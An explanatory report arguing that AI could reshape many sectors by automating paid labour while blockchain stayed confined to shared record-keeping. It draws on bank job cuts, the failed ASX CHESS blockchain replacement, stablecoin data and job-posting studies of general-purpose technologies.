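# Why AI could reshape many sectors when blockchain did not: the automation argument

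## The argument and the ideas it uses

The automation argument, from the economics of AI, offers a reason why AI could change many sectors of the economy when blockchain did not, although enthusiasts made similar predictions about blockchain in the 2010s. A blockchain is a ledger copied across many computers, with cryptography linking the entries so that past records are hard to alter. This makes it a better way to keep shared records, mostly within the existing financial system. AI's uses are not fixed in this way, because they depend on capabilities that nobody has yet seen. If these come to include the work that employers pay people to do, AI could replace labour in any firm.

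Standard Chartered, an international bank based in London, has lately been doing some of both. In August 2026, Standard Chartered (2026) announced that it and HSBC had made the first live cross-border transaction on a blockchain-based ledger run by Swift, the network that banks use to send each other payment messages. The two banks recorded what they owed as tokenised deposits, which are ordinary bank money recorded on a blockchain-style ledger. Swift's ledger then matched and netted the debts. Final settlement, the step that discharges the debt, still went "through existing systems". If such transactions become routine, customers should be able to move money across borders at any hour, but the bank would otherwise change little.

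Three months earlier, Standard Chartered had told investors that it would cut more than 15% of its corporate function roles by 2030 while expanding its use of automation and AI. Aaj TV's *StanChart to cut over 7,000 jobs* (2026) cited a Reuters calculation that this would remove over 7,000 of about 52,000 such roles. Retail Banker International quoted the chief executive, Bill Winters, as describing role reductions "in favour of the machines".

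Now suppose the bank went further and gave an AI the work of its analysts, lawyers and call-centre staff. Other banks have taken steps in this direction. Crosman (2026), in *AI is starting to replace humans in operations, analyst jobs*, reported that some were freezing hiring in certain areas as they deployed more AI. The AI changes who or what does the bank's work, rather than how the bank records what it owes, as the blockchain does. Insurers, hospitals and airlines employ people in these jobs too.

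### Databases, ledgers and blockchains

A database is an organised store of data that programs can search and change. When a customer moves house, for example, the bank's software replaces the old address with the new one. A ledger is a list of transactions (who paid whom, how much and when), and an account's balance is the sum of that account's entries. Most modern ledgers are kept in large databases, each owned by one trusted party. *Blockchain Technology Overview* (Yaga, Mell and colleagues, 2018), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, explains that everyone else must trust the owner to keep backups, check each transaction, leave none out and alter none afterwards.

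A blockchain is a ledger that does not rely on a single owner. Someone making a payment signs it with a private key, a number that only they hold, and any computer in the network can check the signature. Computers in the network gather valid transactions into blocks and add the blocks one after another to the ledger. Many of these computers keep a full copy of the ledger.

Hashing links the blocks into a chain. A hash function turns any text into a short string of characters, called a digest, and even the slightest change to the text gives a different digest. Under one widely used function, the digest of "blockchain0" begins bd4824 and that of "blockchain1" begins db0b9c. Each block contains the digest of the previous block's header, and that header contains a digest of the previous block's transactions. So if someone alters an old payment, the digest of that block's header changes and no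 longer matches the one in the next block. To hide the alteration, they would have to redo every later block, and their copy of the ledger would still not match the others.

The network also needs a rule for deciding who adds the next block. Bitcoin, the cryptocurrency that made blockchain widely known after its launch in 2009, uses a puzzle. Yaga and colleagues give a small example: find a number that, placed after the word "blockchain", produces a digest starting with six zeros. A computer that counts up from 0 tries more than 10 million numbers before it reaches a solution at 10,730,895, but checking that solution takes one attempt. Because the search takes so much computation, it is hard for any one participant to take control of what gets added to the ledger.

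Bitcoin lets anyone read the ledger and add to it. A permissioned ledger lets only approved parties read or write, as a group of banks might prefer. Participants who know each other and can go to court if one of them cheats have less need for Bitcoin's puzzles, which take a lot of computing power.

In both cases people correct a mistake by adding an entry that supersedes the earlier one, so the full history stays visible. Some blockchains also hold programs called smart contracts. The network's computers run these programs and record the results in the ledger. A smart contract might release a payment once a delivery is on record.

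### What an AI model is

Programmers write most software, including the rules of a blockchain, as explicit instructions. A large AI model is instead a network of simple calculating units, and the strengths of the connections between them, called weights, determine its output for a given input. Developers give the model examples, and an algorithm sets the weights by adjusting them slightly to reduce the error each time the output is wrong.

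The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers do this at scale. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model, for instance by rewarding outputs that people prefer, or correct answers in mathematics and programming, which a computer can check. They may then connect the model to tools such as a web browser or a computer's controls. An AI agent is a model set up to use such tools over many steps to pursue a goal.

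The product is what Bengio and colleagues call general-purpose AI, which can perform a variety of tasks and is not specialised for a single function or domain. Economists use the similar phrase "general-purpose technology" to mean one that is widely used, keeps improving and prompts further inventions in the sectors that use it. One AI model can summarise a contract, write computer code and answer a customer's complaint, although nobody wrote rules for contracts or complaints. Developers have to test a model after training to learn what it can do.

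In this report, a capability is something an AI system can do to a given standard, whether or not anyone has put it to use. A model that could draft a sound loan agreement has that capability even if no bank has ever asked it for one.

### Tasks, jobs, automation and augmentation

A task is a unit of work, and a job is a bundle of tasks. A call-centre worker confirms callers' identities, answers routine questions, records complaints, calms angry people and passes hard cases to a specialist. AI may be able to do some of these tasks and not others, so it makes more sense to ask which tasks it can do than which jobs it can do.

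Automation means that a machine does a task that an employer used to pay a person to do. Augmentation means that a machine makes a person more productive at a task they still do. Barclays, another British bank, has examples of both in its call centres. Its finance director, Anna Cross, said in October 2026 that better customer-facing technology had cut call volumes by 10% in a year, and that better technology inside the call centres had made staff more productive (Mawson, 2026, *Barclays calls AI ‘icing on the cake’ as it culls jobs*). The fall in calls looks like automation, since staff no longer handle those enquiries, although some of the work may have passed to customers who now serve themselves. The rise in productivity is augmentation. Cross did not say how much of either came from AI.

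Augmentation, like automation, can reduce the number of jobs. Suppose a bank needs as much software as ten developers can write, and an AI tool makes each of them 25% more productive. Eight can now do the work of ten, though no machine has taken over the job of developer. But cheaper software may lead the bank to order more of it and keep all ten. Barclays is cutting about 5,000 posts, and Cross said that the savings in support functions would include "fewer developers as AI makes our people more productive".

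Job cuts at a firm that uses AI are not necessarily caused by AI. Barclays' chief executive called AI "the icing on the cake, not the cake". In *AI is coming for bankers* (Cameron, 2026), Carsten Maple of the University of Warwick says it would be wrong to attribute all 5,000 cuts to AI, because the bank is also running a broad cost-cutting programme.

### The argument in four premises

With these notions in place, the argument runs as follows.

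1. Blockchain does one kind of thing: it keeps shared records.
2. The design of an AI model does not fix its uses, which depend on capabilities that nobody yet knows.
3. Those capabilities may include most of the tasks that employers pay people to do.
4. Every sector pays for labour.

Therefore AI could change many sectors in a way that blockchain could not.

Premise 1 is about the kind of work blockchain does, and it doesn't claim that only banks can use it. Hospitals, shipping companies and land registries also keep records, so someone might object that blockchain could reach every sector by the same reasoning. A defender of the argument can grant this, because blockchain would change how these organisations keep and share records while their nurses, dockers and surveyors carried on as before. Smart contracts fit the premise a little less well, since they act on records as well as storing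 them, but they follow rules that someone has written in advance.

According to premise 2, AI is an open-ended technology, meaning that people discover its range of uses as its capabilities grow. This doesn't imply that AI will have many uses, because a technology whose limits are unknown could turn out to have few. The argument therefore also needs premise 3, which names one thing that the unknown capabilities might include. Someone who expects AI to stall well short of doing most paid work can accept premise 2 and still reject the conclusion.

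Premise 4 is the least controversial, but without it the claims about tasks would not support a conclusion about sectors. For most inventions, people have to find a separate use in each industry. A machine that could do the work of an accounts clerk would already have a use wherever there are accounts, and one that could do most paid tasks would have a use in every firm that pays workers.

The conclusion uses the word "could", and the argument is interesting only if the chance is large enough to be worth planning for. A claim of bare logical possibility would be nearly empty, because almost any technology could conceivably change almost anything. The size of the chance depends mostly on premise 3. Even on the stronger reading, the conclusion does not mean that AI will replace most paid work.

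The argument also doesn't predict how fast the change will happen. Standard Chartered plans to cut 15% of one category of staff by 2030. Someone who accepts all four premises could expect the wider change to happen faster than that, or to take several decades.

Finally, the conclusion does not say that workers will lose overall, so it is compatible with Winters's optimism about jobs. According to 凤凰网's *渣打CEO回应AI失业潮* (2026), a Chinese news report, he told an investment summit in Hong Kong in November 2026 that Standard Chartered had about 100,000 employees, roughly as many as when he arrived eleven years before. In between, he said, automation had removed some 25,000 posts and the bank had created others in their place. This shows that a firm can automate a great deal of work without reducing its workforce, but it is weak evidence about what comes next. A steady total does not show whether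 the people who lost the old posts got the new ones, most of those eleven years came before today's AI models, and Winters was trying to reassure staff after an outcry over his remark in May that the bank was replacing "lower-value human capital".

### An early version: Roubini in 2018

The contrast between AI and blockchain predates the current generation of AI. In *Blockchain’s Broken Promises*, a January 2018 article for the opinion site Project Syndicate, the economist Nouriel Roubini argued that AI, big data and the "Internet of Things" (everyday devices with network connections) were driving a revolution in financial services, and that blockchain was not. He pointed to payment services with hundreds of millions of daily users, lending decisions made in seconds instead of weeks, faster insurance underwriting and fraud monitoring, and "robo-advisers", programs that manage investments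 automatically.

By his count, blockchain had only one application after almost a decade, cryptocurrencies, and he thought Bitcoin failed even as a currency. He rejected the comparison with the early internet, which had quickly produced email, the World Wide Web and millions of viable businesses. He accepted that the underlying technology had more potential than the coins, but thought it lacked the common protocols that had made the internet accessible to everyone. His count is now out of date, because besides the Standard Chartered transaction, Britain's largest banks have used blockchain-based deposits to move money between one another, according to Euronews' *UK major banks make first interbank payments with tokenised deposits* (2026).

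Roubini compared what the two technologies were already doing within one industry. He made no claims about capabilities that AI did not yet have or about paid work in other sectors. He came closest to discussing automation when he said that robo-advisers could do as well as expensive human advisers or better. So the article contains something like premise 1 and an observation about AI in finance, but not premise 3 or 4.

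Some five weeks later, in March 2018, Roubini (2018) described blockchain's limits more exactly in *The Blockchain Pipe Dream*. He predicted that its uses would be confined to "specific, well-defined, and complex applications" in which transparency and resistance to tampering matter more than speed, such as communication with self-driving cars and drones. Neither example has much to do with banking, so he was limiting the kind of job blockchain can do, not the industries that might use it.

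## What blockchain does and what bounded its reach

Premise 1 holds that blockchain does one kind of thing, keeping shared records. Testing it means asking what a shared record is worth, and to whom. In *Some Simple Economics of the Blockchain*, the economists Catalini and Gans (2016) identify two costs that blockchain lowers. The cost of verification is the cost of checking the facts about a transaction, and the cost of networking is the cost of starting and running a market without a company in charge of it.

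### Cheaper checking and cheaper networks

Someone who buys a coat in a shop can inspect the coat, and the shopkeeper can inspect the cash. Online, neither can do this, so a bank or card company acts as an intermediary. It confirms that the buyer has the money, keeps a record and handles disputes. It charges a fee, sees everyone's data and can refuse a payment. On a blockchain, participants can check a recorded payment themselves. Catalini and Gans call this check "costless", meaning that its cost is negligible compared with the value of the transaction.

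The saving is largest when something goes wrong. If two banks' books disagree about a bond trade, staff at both banks have to search their logs for the error, and they may need an outside auditor. If the banks shared one ledger, they would have only one set of entries to check. Savings like this make existing services cheaper, which is mostly what firms wanted from blockchain. Catalini and Gans describe companies trying it to cut the cost of settling trades and reconciling accounts.

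Cheaper networking can create services that did not exist before. A new marketplace is nearly useless while it has few users, and a company normally spends investors' money to get past that stage. Bitcoin had no company behind it, but its rules rewarded the people who kept the ledger with new bitcoins. These would be worth more if the network grew, so early users had a reason to join and bring in others. Within eight years the total value of all bitcoins rose from nothing to $180 billion. Other projects copied the method, including Filecoin, whose users earn tokens for storing other people's data.

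A network can pay people in its own currency only if everyone can easily check who holds how much. But a ledger can be easy to check without such a network, as when a group of banks shares one and runs it themselves.

### What a ledger cannot know

Some blockchains also hold programs called smart contracts, which make it easy to check rules as well as records. Suppose a farmer and an insurer agree on a formula for drought insurance and put it in a program on the ledger, together with the insurer's money. The program reads rainfall figures from several weather services. If the average for June falls below 20 millimetres, it pays the farmer. Otherwise, it returns the money to the insurer. The farmer doesn't have to file a claim, and the insurer cannot refuse to pay.

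But the computers that keep the ledger cannot measure how much rain fell. They can check that a weather service signed a figure and that the program applied the formula correctly. If the figure is wrong, every copy of the ledger will record the same wrong payment. Programmers call such an outside data source an oracle, and the farmer has to trust it instead of the insurer's claims department.

Catalini and Gans call this gap between the ledger and the world the "last mile" problem. Bitcoin mostly avoids it because a bitcoin is only an entry in the ledger. Diamonds are also fairly easy to track, because each stone can be identified by physical properties that are easy to measure and hard to fake, which a company called Everledger records. Most goods are harder. A ledger can show that a supplier recorded a crate of fish as fresh, but not that the fish was fresh. Linking a record to a particular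 person is also hard, because it costs as much with a blockchain as with older methods. Sensors and tamper-proof GPS units can narrow the gap, but someone has to install and vouch for them.

This is the proposed reason blockchain had found so little use outside cryptocurrency and financial technology. Finance is the sector where most things people want to record are already records.

### The claim that blockchain is general-purpose

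Despite this, Catalini and Gans classify blockchain as a general-purpose technology, like the steam engine, electricity and the internet. If they are right, the contrast with AI looks much weaker, so the strongest case for their claim is worth considering.

A ledger entry can stand for almost anything that people own or owe: currency, company shares, a copyright, a clause in a contract, an hour of computing. Every sector buys, sells and makes contracts, just as every sector pays for labour, so blockchain seems to have its own counterpart to premise 4. General-purpose technologies also spread slowly and need other inventions before their benefits appear, so low uptake after ten or fifteen years is weak evidence against one. Blockchain is also more than a component for banks to plug into their systems, because a public chain lets people trade without a platform owner, which threatens the owner's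 business. Catalini and Gans expected middlemen to remain but lose market power.

The last point is correct, and anyone who describes blockchain as just a better database for banks is ignoring public chains. The comparison with labour is less convincing. Every firm makes transactions and pays workers, but recording and checking transactions is usually a small part of the cost of supplying what a firm sells.

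The journal version of *Some Simple Economics of the Blockchain* itself ends with a list of "fairly narrow conditions" under which the technology adds substantial value:

- The last mile problem is mild, and digital checking can improve without handing control to a middleman.
- Cheaper networking lets users, developers and investors share a platform's earnings more efficiently.
- The two savings together make new kinds of digital property possible.
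- Users need more privacy and more control over their data.

Where none of these holds, Catalini and Gans expected conventional centralised systems to survive. Their two claims are compatible, since a ledger can record almost anything even if using a blockchain to do so is only sometimes worth the trouble. The automation argument relies on the second claim.

### Public chains and permissioned ledgers

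The two savings also explain why blockchain projects went in two directions. The creators of public chains wanted to replace institutions. Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto, promised payments "without the need for a trusted third party". Companies that built permissioned ledgers mostly wanted to make existing institutions work better. Catalini and Gans point out that a permissioned ledger lowers the cost of verification but not the cost of networking, because its owners decide who may update it. Everyone else has to trust those owners, much as they would any other platform's owner.

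Openness also has drawbacks, which the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution that serves the world's central banks, set out in *Anchoring trust in money* (2026). A public chain has to pay the strangers who maintain its ledger, and as traffic grows, fees rise and confirmations slow down. Attempts to fix this have split activity across many chains that do not communicate easily. Anyone can see the transactions, which banks and their clients may not want. The BIS considers permissioned ledgers a more natural fit for regulated finance, although it warns that they can become "walled gardens" that limit competition. The BIS has an interest here, since its members issue the money that public chains compete with, but users of those chains also complain about fees and congestion.

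### Replacing CHESS

The Australian Securities Exchange (ASX) tried to put a permissioned ledger at the centre of a national stock market. Its existing system, CHESS, records who owns which shares and swaps shares for money a couple of days after each trade. The software was about 25 years old and written in COBOL, a programming language from 1959. According to the Parliament of Australia's *The ASX CHESS Replacement Project*, the replacement was supposed to keep CHESS's existing functions, add others that customers had asked for, modernise the hardware and security, and give users the option of connecting through a blockchain-style ledger.

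In January 2016 the exchange chose a startup called Digital Asset to build a prototype, and in December 2017 it announced that Digital Asset's technology would replace CHESS. In this design, unlike Bitcoin's, only ASX would be able to write to the ledger, and it would control what each user could see (Reserve Bank of Australia, *Assessment of ASX Clearing and Settlement Facilities*, 2022). Brokers would still have to trust ASX to keep the record.

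The launch date slipped from April 2021 to April 2023, and then to late 2024 at the earliest. ASX asked the consulting firm Accenture for an independent review. The *ASX CHESS Replacement Application Delivery Review* (2022) traced the main technical problem to latency, the delay between sending a transaction and having it confirmed. Each transaction had to travel from the CHESS application through another computer to the ledger, wait for the ledger's computers to agree, and travel back.

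Delays matter because two transactions may need to change the same record. If a broker's account holds 1,000 shares and sales of 100 and 200 arrive together, both start from 1,000. Suppose the sale of 100 finishes first and changes the balance to 900. If the second sale then wrote 800, it would erase the first, so the system has to reject it and run it again from 900. The longer each round trip takes, the more often transactions collide. The developers batched transactions to reduce the problem, but the software limited batch size, and staff might have to repair the ledger by hand if a batch failed partway through.

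Accenture found that settlement failed in tests with more than 100,000 transactions because of faulty data or because time ran out. Digital Asset had delivered 63% of the planned software for testing, but that figure overstated its progress. Most of the delivered software covered the system's functions rather than its speed and reliability, and planned redesigns would affect about 45% of the functions already delivered.

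On 17 November 2022 ASX paused the project and wrote off A$245–255 million before tax. Its users lost money as well. Computershare, which keeps share registers for companies, had assigned more than 60 people to the project over five years, at a cost of A$15–20 million. A stockbrokers' trade association surveyed its members, and the third who replied reported spending A$69 million in total.

### The technology or the project?

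Legal academics Helen Bird and William Klein blamed the way ASX ran the project. In evidence that the parliamentary committee summarises in the governance chapter of *The ASX CHESS Replacement Project*, they argued that ASX never settled whether it wanted a like-for-like replacement or something much more ambitious, kept changing the requirements, and did not properly identify the risk that the system would be too slow at full scale. ASX answered that it had consulted the industry for two years and that the industry had not wanted a like-for-like replacement.

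Other evidence supports what Bird and Klein say about the project's management. Accenture found that ASX and Digital Asset worked separately and had different ideas of how far along they were. According to the agreed facts in the Federal Court's judgment, *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v ASX Limited (No 2)* (2026), the project's steering group rated it "red" in December 2021. Seven weeks later, ASX told the market that the project was "progressing well". In July 2026, the court fined ASX A$20.5 million for that statement.

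Digital Asset blamed the specification, saying that ASX wanted a transformed system that would also preserve the old one's processes, including a way of netting trades (combining a broker's purchases and sales into one obligation) that no modern system could perform at the required scale. It also recalled an early estimate of two million trades a day, but trading during the pandemic reached about 7.2 million in March 2020 and the target rose to around 15 million. ASX disputed this, saying that two million was only for the proof of concept and that it had always wanted ten million at launch.

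Some of the latency was inherent, since a ledger that several computers must agree on is slower than one that a single computer updates. Accenture nevertheless judged the code to be of high quality, and the Reserve Bank of Australia understood that the software could handle current volumes in normal conditions. Finclear, a smaller financial firm, told the Parliament of Australia's committee that it had built a working platform with Digital Asset's technology. It seems that the technology made the system slow and that poor management let the problem go undiscovered until it was very expensive to fix. The committee concluded that the regulators and the Treasury, as well as ASX, should have monitored risks such as scalability more carefully.

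ASX's second attempt to replace its system allows a partial comparison with the ledger. ASX turned to Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian technology company, for what Business News Australia's *ASX agrees to pay $20.5m penalty over misleading statements* calls a conventional technology approach. The new clearing service, which works out what each party owes, went live on 20 April 2026, with more than 3.5 million trades that day, according to ASX's *CHESS Release 1 Go-Live* (2026). But FTF News' *Progress Report on ASX's CHESS Moves* explains that settlement, the part that had failed under load in the ledger version, is not due until 2029, so conventional software has not yet been shown to handle it.

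For premise 1, ASX's role in the market matters more than speed. Accenture observed that ASX was "the central source of truth" in the market, and that this removed many of the benefits of a distributed ledger. The project accepted added latency and complexity so that participants could agree on records without a trusted party, but the market already had one. Even if ASX had managed the project well and launched on time, brokers would probably have received little more than a modernised CHESS. One failure, well known because it was expensive, can't show that every permissioned ledger will go the same way, but it does give a reason to ask whether the next one's users lack a party they are willing to trust.

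### Who else has to join

A shared ledger becomes more useful as more organizations join, which slows adoption in a way that AI largely avoids. Suppose that connecting to a ledger costs a bank $10 million and then saves it $1 million a year for every other bank on the ledger. The first bank to connect saves nothing. With two others on the ledger, it recovers its money in five years, and with twenty others, in six months. Each bank might therefore sensibly wait, even if every bank might gain if all of them joined.

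The Swift ledger that Standard Chartered and HSBC used in August 2026 needed at least those two banks and Swift to take part before any transaction could happen. Project Agorá, a prototype for cross-border payments that the BIS describes, brought together eight central banks and more than 40 regulated institutions. Barclays, however, did not need HSBC to do the same when it improved the technology in its call centres. A tool that makes a bank's own staff more productive benefits that bank whether or not any other bank buys it. Some uses of AI do depend on other firms. For example, a firm that wants an AI agent to negotiate with its suppliers needs suppliers who will deal with one. But a great deal of paid work happens inside a single firm, which can decide alone whether to use AI for it.

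Blockchain's advocates answer with the networking saving that Catalini and Gans describe, which comes from paying early joiners in tokens that gain value as others follow. This worked for Bitcoin, but it also attracted speculators and frauds, and Catalini and Gans acknowledge that the resulting bubbles diverted attention from developing the technology.

ASX had a different solution, because it could make everyone join. Almost all Australian share trades depended on CHESS, so brokers and registries had to prepare for whatever replaced it. DigFin, a financial news site, reports that some feared the new technology would cut them out and that most complained about the cost of upgrading their own systems. An official of the Australian regulator told the committee that ASX had changed the launch date four times, and each change upset plans that firms had made a year or two ahead. An operator powerful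 enough to bring everyone onto a ledger is usually one that everyone already relies on, and a blockchain adds the least when there is such an operator.

### Where blockchain found a use

Blockchain's largest success after cryptocurrencies is the stablecoin, a token on a public chain whose issuer aims to keep it worth a fixed amount, nearly always one US dollar. Issuers of the main coins back them with safe assets such as short-term US government debt. Stablecoins did not need many institutions to join at once, because a company can issue one by itself and let it circulate among anyone who wants it. The BIS notes that tokenised deposits, by contrast, need many banks to sign up together.

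The BIS put the value of all stablecoins at about $320 billion at the end of May 2026. *Foreign demand for stablecoins and the US dollar* (Ahmed and Aldasoro, 2026), a bulletin of 3 December, gives a figure of around $300 billion and finds that the main dollar coins have levelled off since the end of 2025 as cryptoasset prices fell. About 99% of the market by value is in dollars. By the estimates the bulletin collects, people outside the United States own between two thirds and three quarters of all stablecoins. Most of those coins are in emerging and developing economies, where they let people hold dollars without an American bank account.

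Those sums are large, but small compared with the system they might replace. Stablecoin transactions came to an estimated $28 trillion in 2025, which the BIS equates to less than three business weeks of traffic on the largest US wholesale payment systems. The true figure is far lower, because many of those transactions only move coins between wallets with the same owner. Most of the activity is trading in other cryptoassets. EconoTimes' *ECB finds stablecoins reach 5% of euro area consumers in survey* (2026) reports that 5% of consumers in the euro area held stablecoins in August 2025.

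Tokenised securities, which are conventional investments such as bonds or fund shares recorded on a blockchain-style ledger, are at an earlier stage. In April 2026, economists at the ECB, the euro area's central bank, described the market for tokenised money market funds, which hold safe short-term debt, as small but growing rapidly. Many of these funds put their shares on public blockchains but let only approved wallets hold them directly, according to the BIS bulletin *The rise of tokenised money market funds* (2025).

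The largest figure for tokenisation comes from repo, in which one institution borrows from another by selling securities and agreeing to buy them back shortly afterwards at a slightly higher price. An earlier report to the G20 by a BIS committee, as summarised by the research firm Finadium, counted more than $1 trillion a month in tokenised repo. The same committee still called the overall scale of tokenisation small. Monthly volumes also overstate the amount on loan, because a loan renewed every night is counted each time.

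All of these uses fit premise 1, because each transfers an entry in a ledger. They also fit the last mile account, since dollars, bonds and repo loans were already records before anyone put them on a blockchain. But stablecoins contradict the idea that blockchain mostly works within existing institutions. They developed outside the banks, on public chains, and gave many people in poorer countries something their own banks did not offer. Stablecoin issuers still depend on the old system, because they hold their reserves in government debt and bank accounts, and they can freeze coins much as a bank can freeze a deposit.

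A defender of the automation argument should therefore replace the claim that blockchain "mostly" works within the existing financial system with a more exact one. Blockchain keeps shared records and applies agreed rules to them, and it is worth using when the facts are already digital and the parties either lack a trusted record-keeper or want to avoid one. Those conditions fit someone saving in dollars in a country with high inflation fairly well, but they hardly fit an Australian stockbroker at all.

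## How to recognise a general-purpose technology early

In the 2010s, Catalini and Gans called blockchain a general-purpose technology, and other scholars said the same of cloud computing, 3D printing, nanotechnology and machine learning, the method of training programs on examples. Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis (2022), in *Could Machine Learning be a General Purpose Technology?*, point out that such claims usually rested on widespread interest in the technology, which is only part of what economists mean by the term. The full definition offers a way to check whether AI looked different from blockchain early on.

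### The definition

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg introduced the idea of general-purpose technologies in 1995. They described technologies with the "potential for pervasive use in a wide range of sectors" and with "technological dynamism", meaning continuing improvement. In a later survey, *General Purpose Technologies* (2010), Bresnahan set out the three criteria that are now standard: wide use, continuing improvement, and invention in the sectors that use the technology.

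The US National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) lists steam engines, electricity, semiconductors and the internet as examples, along with the factory system, which is a way of organising work rather than a machine.

Wide use alone does not make a technology general-purpose. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) give the example of the light bulb. Output per hour grew faster while people were buying their first light bulbs. Once nearly everyone had them, output per hour stayed higher, but light bulbs no longer made it grow.

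Most inventions give a one-time increase in what an economy can produce, but a general-purpose technology can increase it repeatedly because its second and third features reinforce each other. Suppose computers become cheaper, and an airline finds it worthwhile to build a booking system. The airline buys more computers, and the manufacturer spends some of the money on making the next generation better. A hospital that could not afford to computerise its records now can, and its purchases pay for further improvements. The airline benefits from these although it has never dealt with the hospital.

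### Why the gains come late

The loop is slow to start because users have to invent things too, which economists call co-invention. Electricity was first used mainly for street lighting and street railways. Washing machines, refrigerators and factories laid out around electric power came later, and Goldfarb and colleagues say that these brought most of the productivity growth. *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2024) explains the pace of adoption by the cost of adopting and the particular benefit each technology offers.

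Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, found that American productivity growth slowed in the electrification era and more sharply in the information technology era. In *Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, Helpman and Trajtenberg (1996) used a mathematical model to show how adoption by one sector after another can produce two-phase cycles before sustained growth begins.

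There is a further reason for delay, which also makes these technologies hard to spot. The people who could invent the technology often don't know who would use it, and the people who would use it don't know that it is possible. Bresnahan (2012), in *Generality, Recombination, and Reuse*, puts this into a simple formula. An inventor expects to gain

V(A) − r + k × s × V(A,B)

where V(A) is what invention A earns on its own, r is the cost of developing it, V(A,B) is the extra value created if someone combines it with another invention, B, and s is the inventor's share of that extra value. The last term, k, is the probability, as the inventor sees it, of finding a suitable B.

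Suppose an office-equipment firm in the 1930s could develop a new accounting system for $10 million. The system would earn $4 million by itself. It would create another $20 million if combined with an electronic computer, and the firm would get half of that. Nobody has built an electronic computer, so the firm puts the chance of finding one at 10%. It expects to lose $5 million (4 − 10 + 1) and does nothing. If someone else builds a computer for a different reason and the firm can see it working, the chance might rise to 80%. The firm now expects to make $2 million (4 − 10 + 8) and goes ahead.

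IBM already sold data-processing machines to businesses in the 1930s, but it invested overwhelmingly in mechanical and electromechanical ones. Scientists and engineers, often with military funding, built electronic computers for calculations such as artillery tables and the design of the hydrogen bomb. IBM became fully aware of the computer's potential in business only after about 1951, though business turned out to be one of the most valuable uses of computers.

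A technology's first uses can be a poor guide to its best ones. But supporters of any technology, including blockchain and, in 2026, AI, can make this excuse for disappointing early results.

### The relational database

The definition has another weakness as a way to separate AI from blockchain, because the relational database seems to meet it as well. A relational database stores data in tables, such as one for customers and another for orders, and links them by shared entries such as a customer number. A program can then retrieve all the unpaid orders from customers in Leeds without specifying where each record is stored. Shops, hospitals, tax offices and airlines all use relational databases.

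Bresnahan and Yin (2010), in *Reallocating innovative resources around growth bottlenecks*, treat database systems as part of enterprise computing, the large computers and software that automated office work in big organisations. By convention, economists count technologies that people use very closely together as one general-purpose technology. Enterprise computing spread across many industries and kept improving, and database systems let firms build a wide range of their own applications. The software handled accounts receivable (money owed by customers) and inventory control, which had been jobs for clerks. Bresnahan and Yin suggest that "white-collar automation age" would describe the demand behind this period better than "information age".

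Databases changed almost every office in the world, so blockchain could be a kind of database and still be important. As the ASX case suggests, blockchain was held back because ordinary databases already existed and most organisations had someone they trusted to run them.

Finding AI in every sector would not show that AI differs from a database. A sceptic could agree that AI is a general-purpose technology and still expect it to affect offices roughly as databases did, changing a great deal of work over several decades while most people keep a job. Meeting all three criteria would not rule this out.

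The difference must lie in the benefit each technology brings. A database stores and retrieves records, but people still have to decide what to do with them and write the programs that do it. Bresnahan and Yin report that inventing applications for particular firms was the largest cost of enterprise computing, ahead of the computers and general software. According to the automation argument, AI may come to do much of this remaining work, including the programming. Measuring how widely people use AI cannot settle that claim, which is about capabilities, but it can help answer the more modest question of whether AI is following the same path as blockchain.

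### Counting job postings

Researchers used to look for general-purpose technologies in patents, often by counting how many later patents cited earlier ones. These counts mean little until about ten years have passed. Goldfarb and colleagues tried to identify these technologies earlier by looking at the skills employers ask for, since firms usually need people who understand a technology before they can do much with it.

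They used 202,049,236 American job postings that Burning Glass Technologies had collected from over 40,000 online job boards between January 2010 and October 2019. They took their candidates from the "hype cycles" that the consulting firm Gartner had published since 1995, which chart emerging technologies, and kept every technology that Burning Glass also recorded as a skill. This left 21, including machine learning, blockchain, virtual reality and quantum computing. These candidates suit a comparison with blockchain because all 21 had attracted attention as the next big thing.

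Goldfarb and colleagues then calculated four measures for each technology:

- For wide use, how evenly the postings that mentioned it were spread across industries.
- For continuing improvement, how many of those postings were for research jobs.
- Also for continuing improvement, what fraction of them were for research jobs.
- For invention in user sectors, how evenly the research postings were spread across industries.

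The measure of evenness was the Gini coefficient, which economists normally use for income inequality. It runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, towards 1, when one person has everything. Among ten industries of equal size, the coefficient would be 0 if each posted the same number of blockchain jobs, 0.4 if one posted half the jobs and the other nine shared the rest equally, and 0.8 if two posted half each and the others none. A low figure means that a technology is widely spread.

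In a check against a recent method based on patents, most technologies that looked general-purpose in the job postings looked general-purpose in the patents too. The postings also helped predict how many patents each technology would have five years later, beyond what its past patents predicted.

Six of the technologies (machine learning, data science, data mining, big data, business intelligence and natural language processing) often appeared in the same postings, so the main ranking uses machine learning to represent all six, leaving 16 entries. The table gives the 2019 results for machine learning and blockchain, with their ranks out of 16, and the 2010 figures for machine learning.

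| Measure | Machine learning, 2010 | Machine learning, 2019 | Blockchain, 2019 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All postings | 7,255 | 152,002 | 15,829 |
| Gini, all postings | 0.78 | 0.65 (5th) | 0.77 (9th) |
| Research postings | 989 | 19,772 (1st) | 524 (11th) |
| Research share of postings | 13.6% | 13.0% (4th) | 3.3% (11th) |
| Gini, research postings | 0.86 | 0.60 (1st) | 0.89 (9th) |

Goldfarb and colleagues concluded that machine learning and related data technologies were relatively likely to be general-purpose. They judged that blockchain, 3D printing, nanotechnology and the Internet of Things were unlikely to be, at least at that stage. Machine learning ranked only fifth for breadth, behind service-oriented architecture, a way of organising software that few people would call revolutionary. Machine learning stood out because researchers in many industries were working with it.

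The method has some serious limits. It only ranks technologies against each other, with no threshold above which one counts as general-purpose. If all 16 had been failures, one of them would still have come first. The closest thing to a benchmark was telecommunications, which other studies had classed as general-purpose. Machine learning in 2019 looked better than telecommunications did, but telecommunications was a more mature technology. Job postings also may not lead to hires, and employers may mention a fashionable skill they have little use for. A posting for a researcher doesn't show whether that person will improve the technology or only use it, as most biologists use microscopes without improving them.

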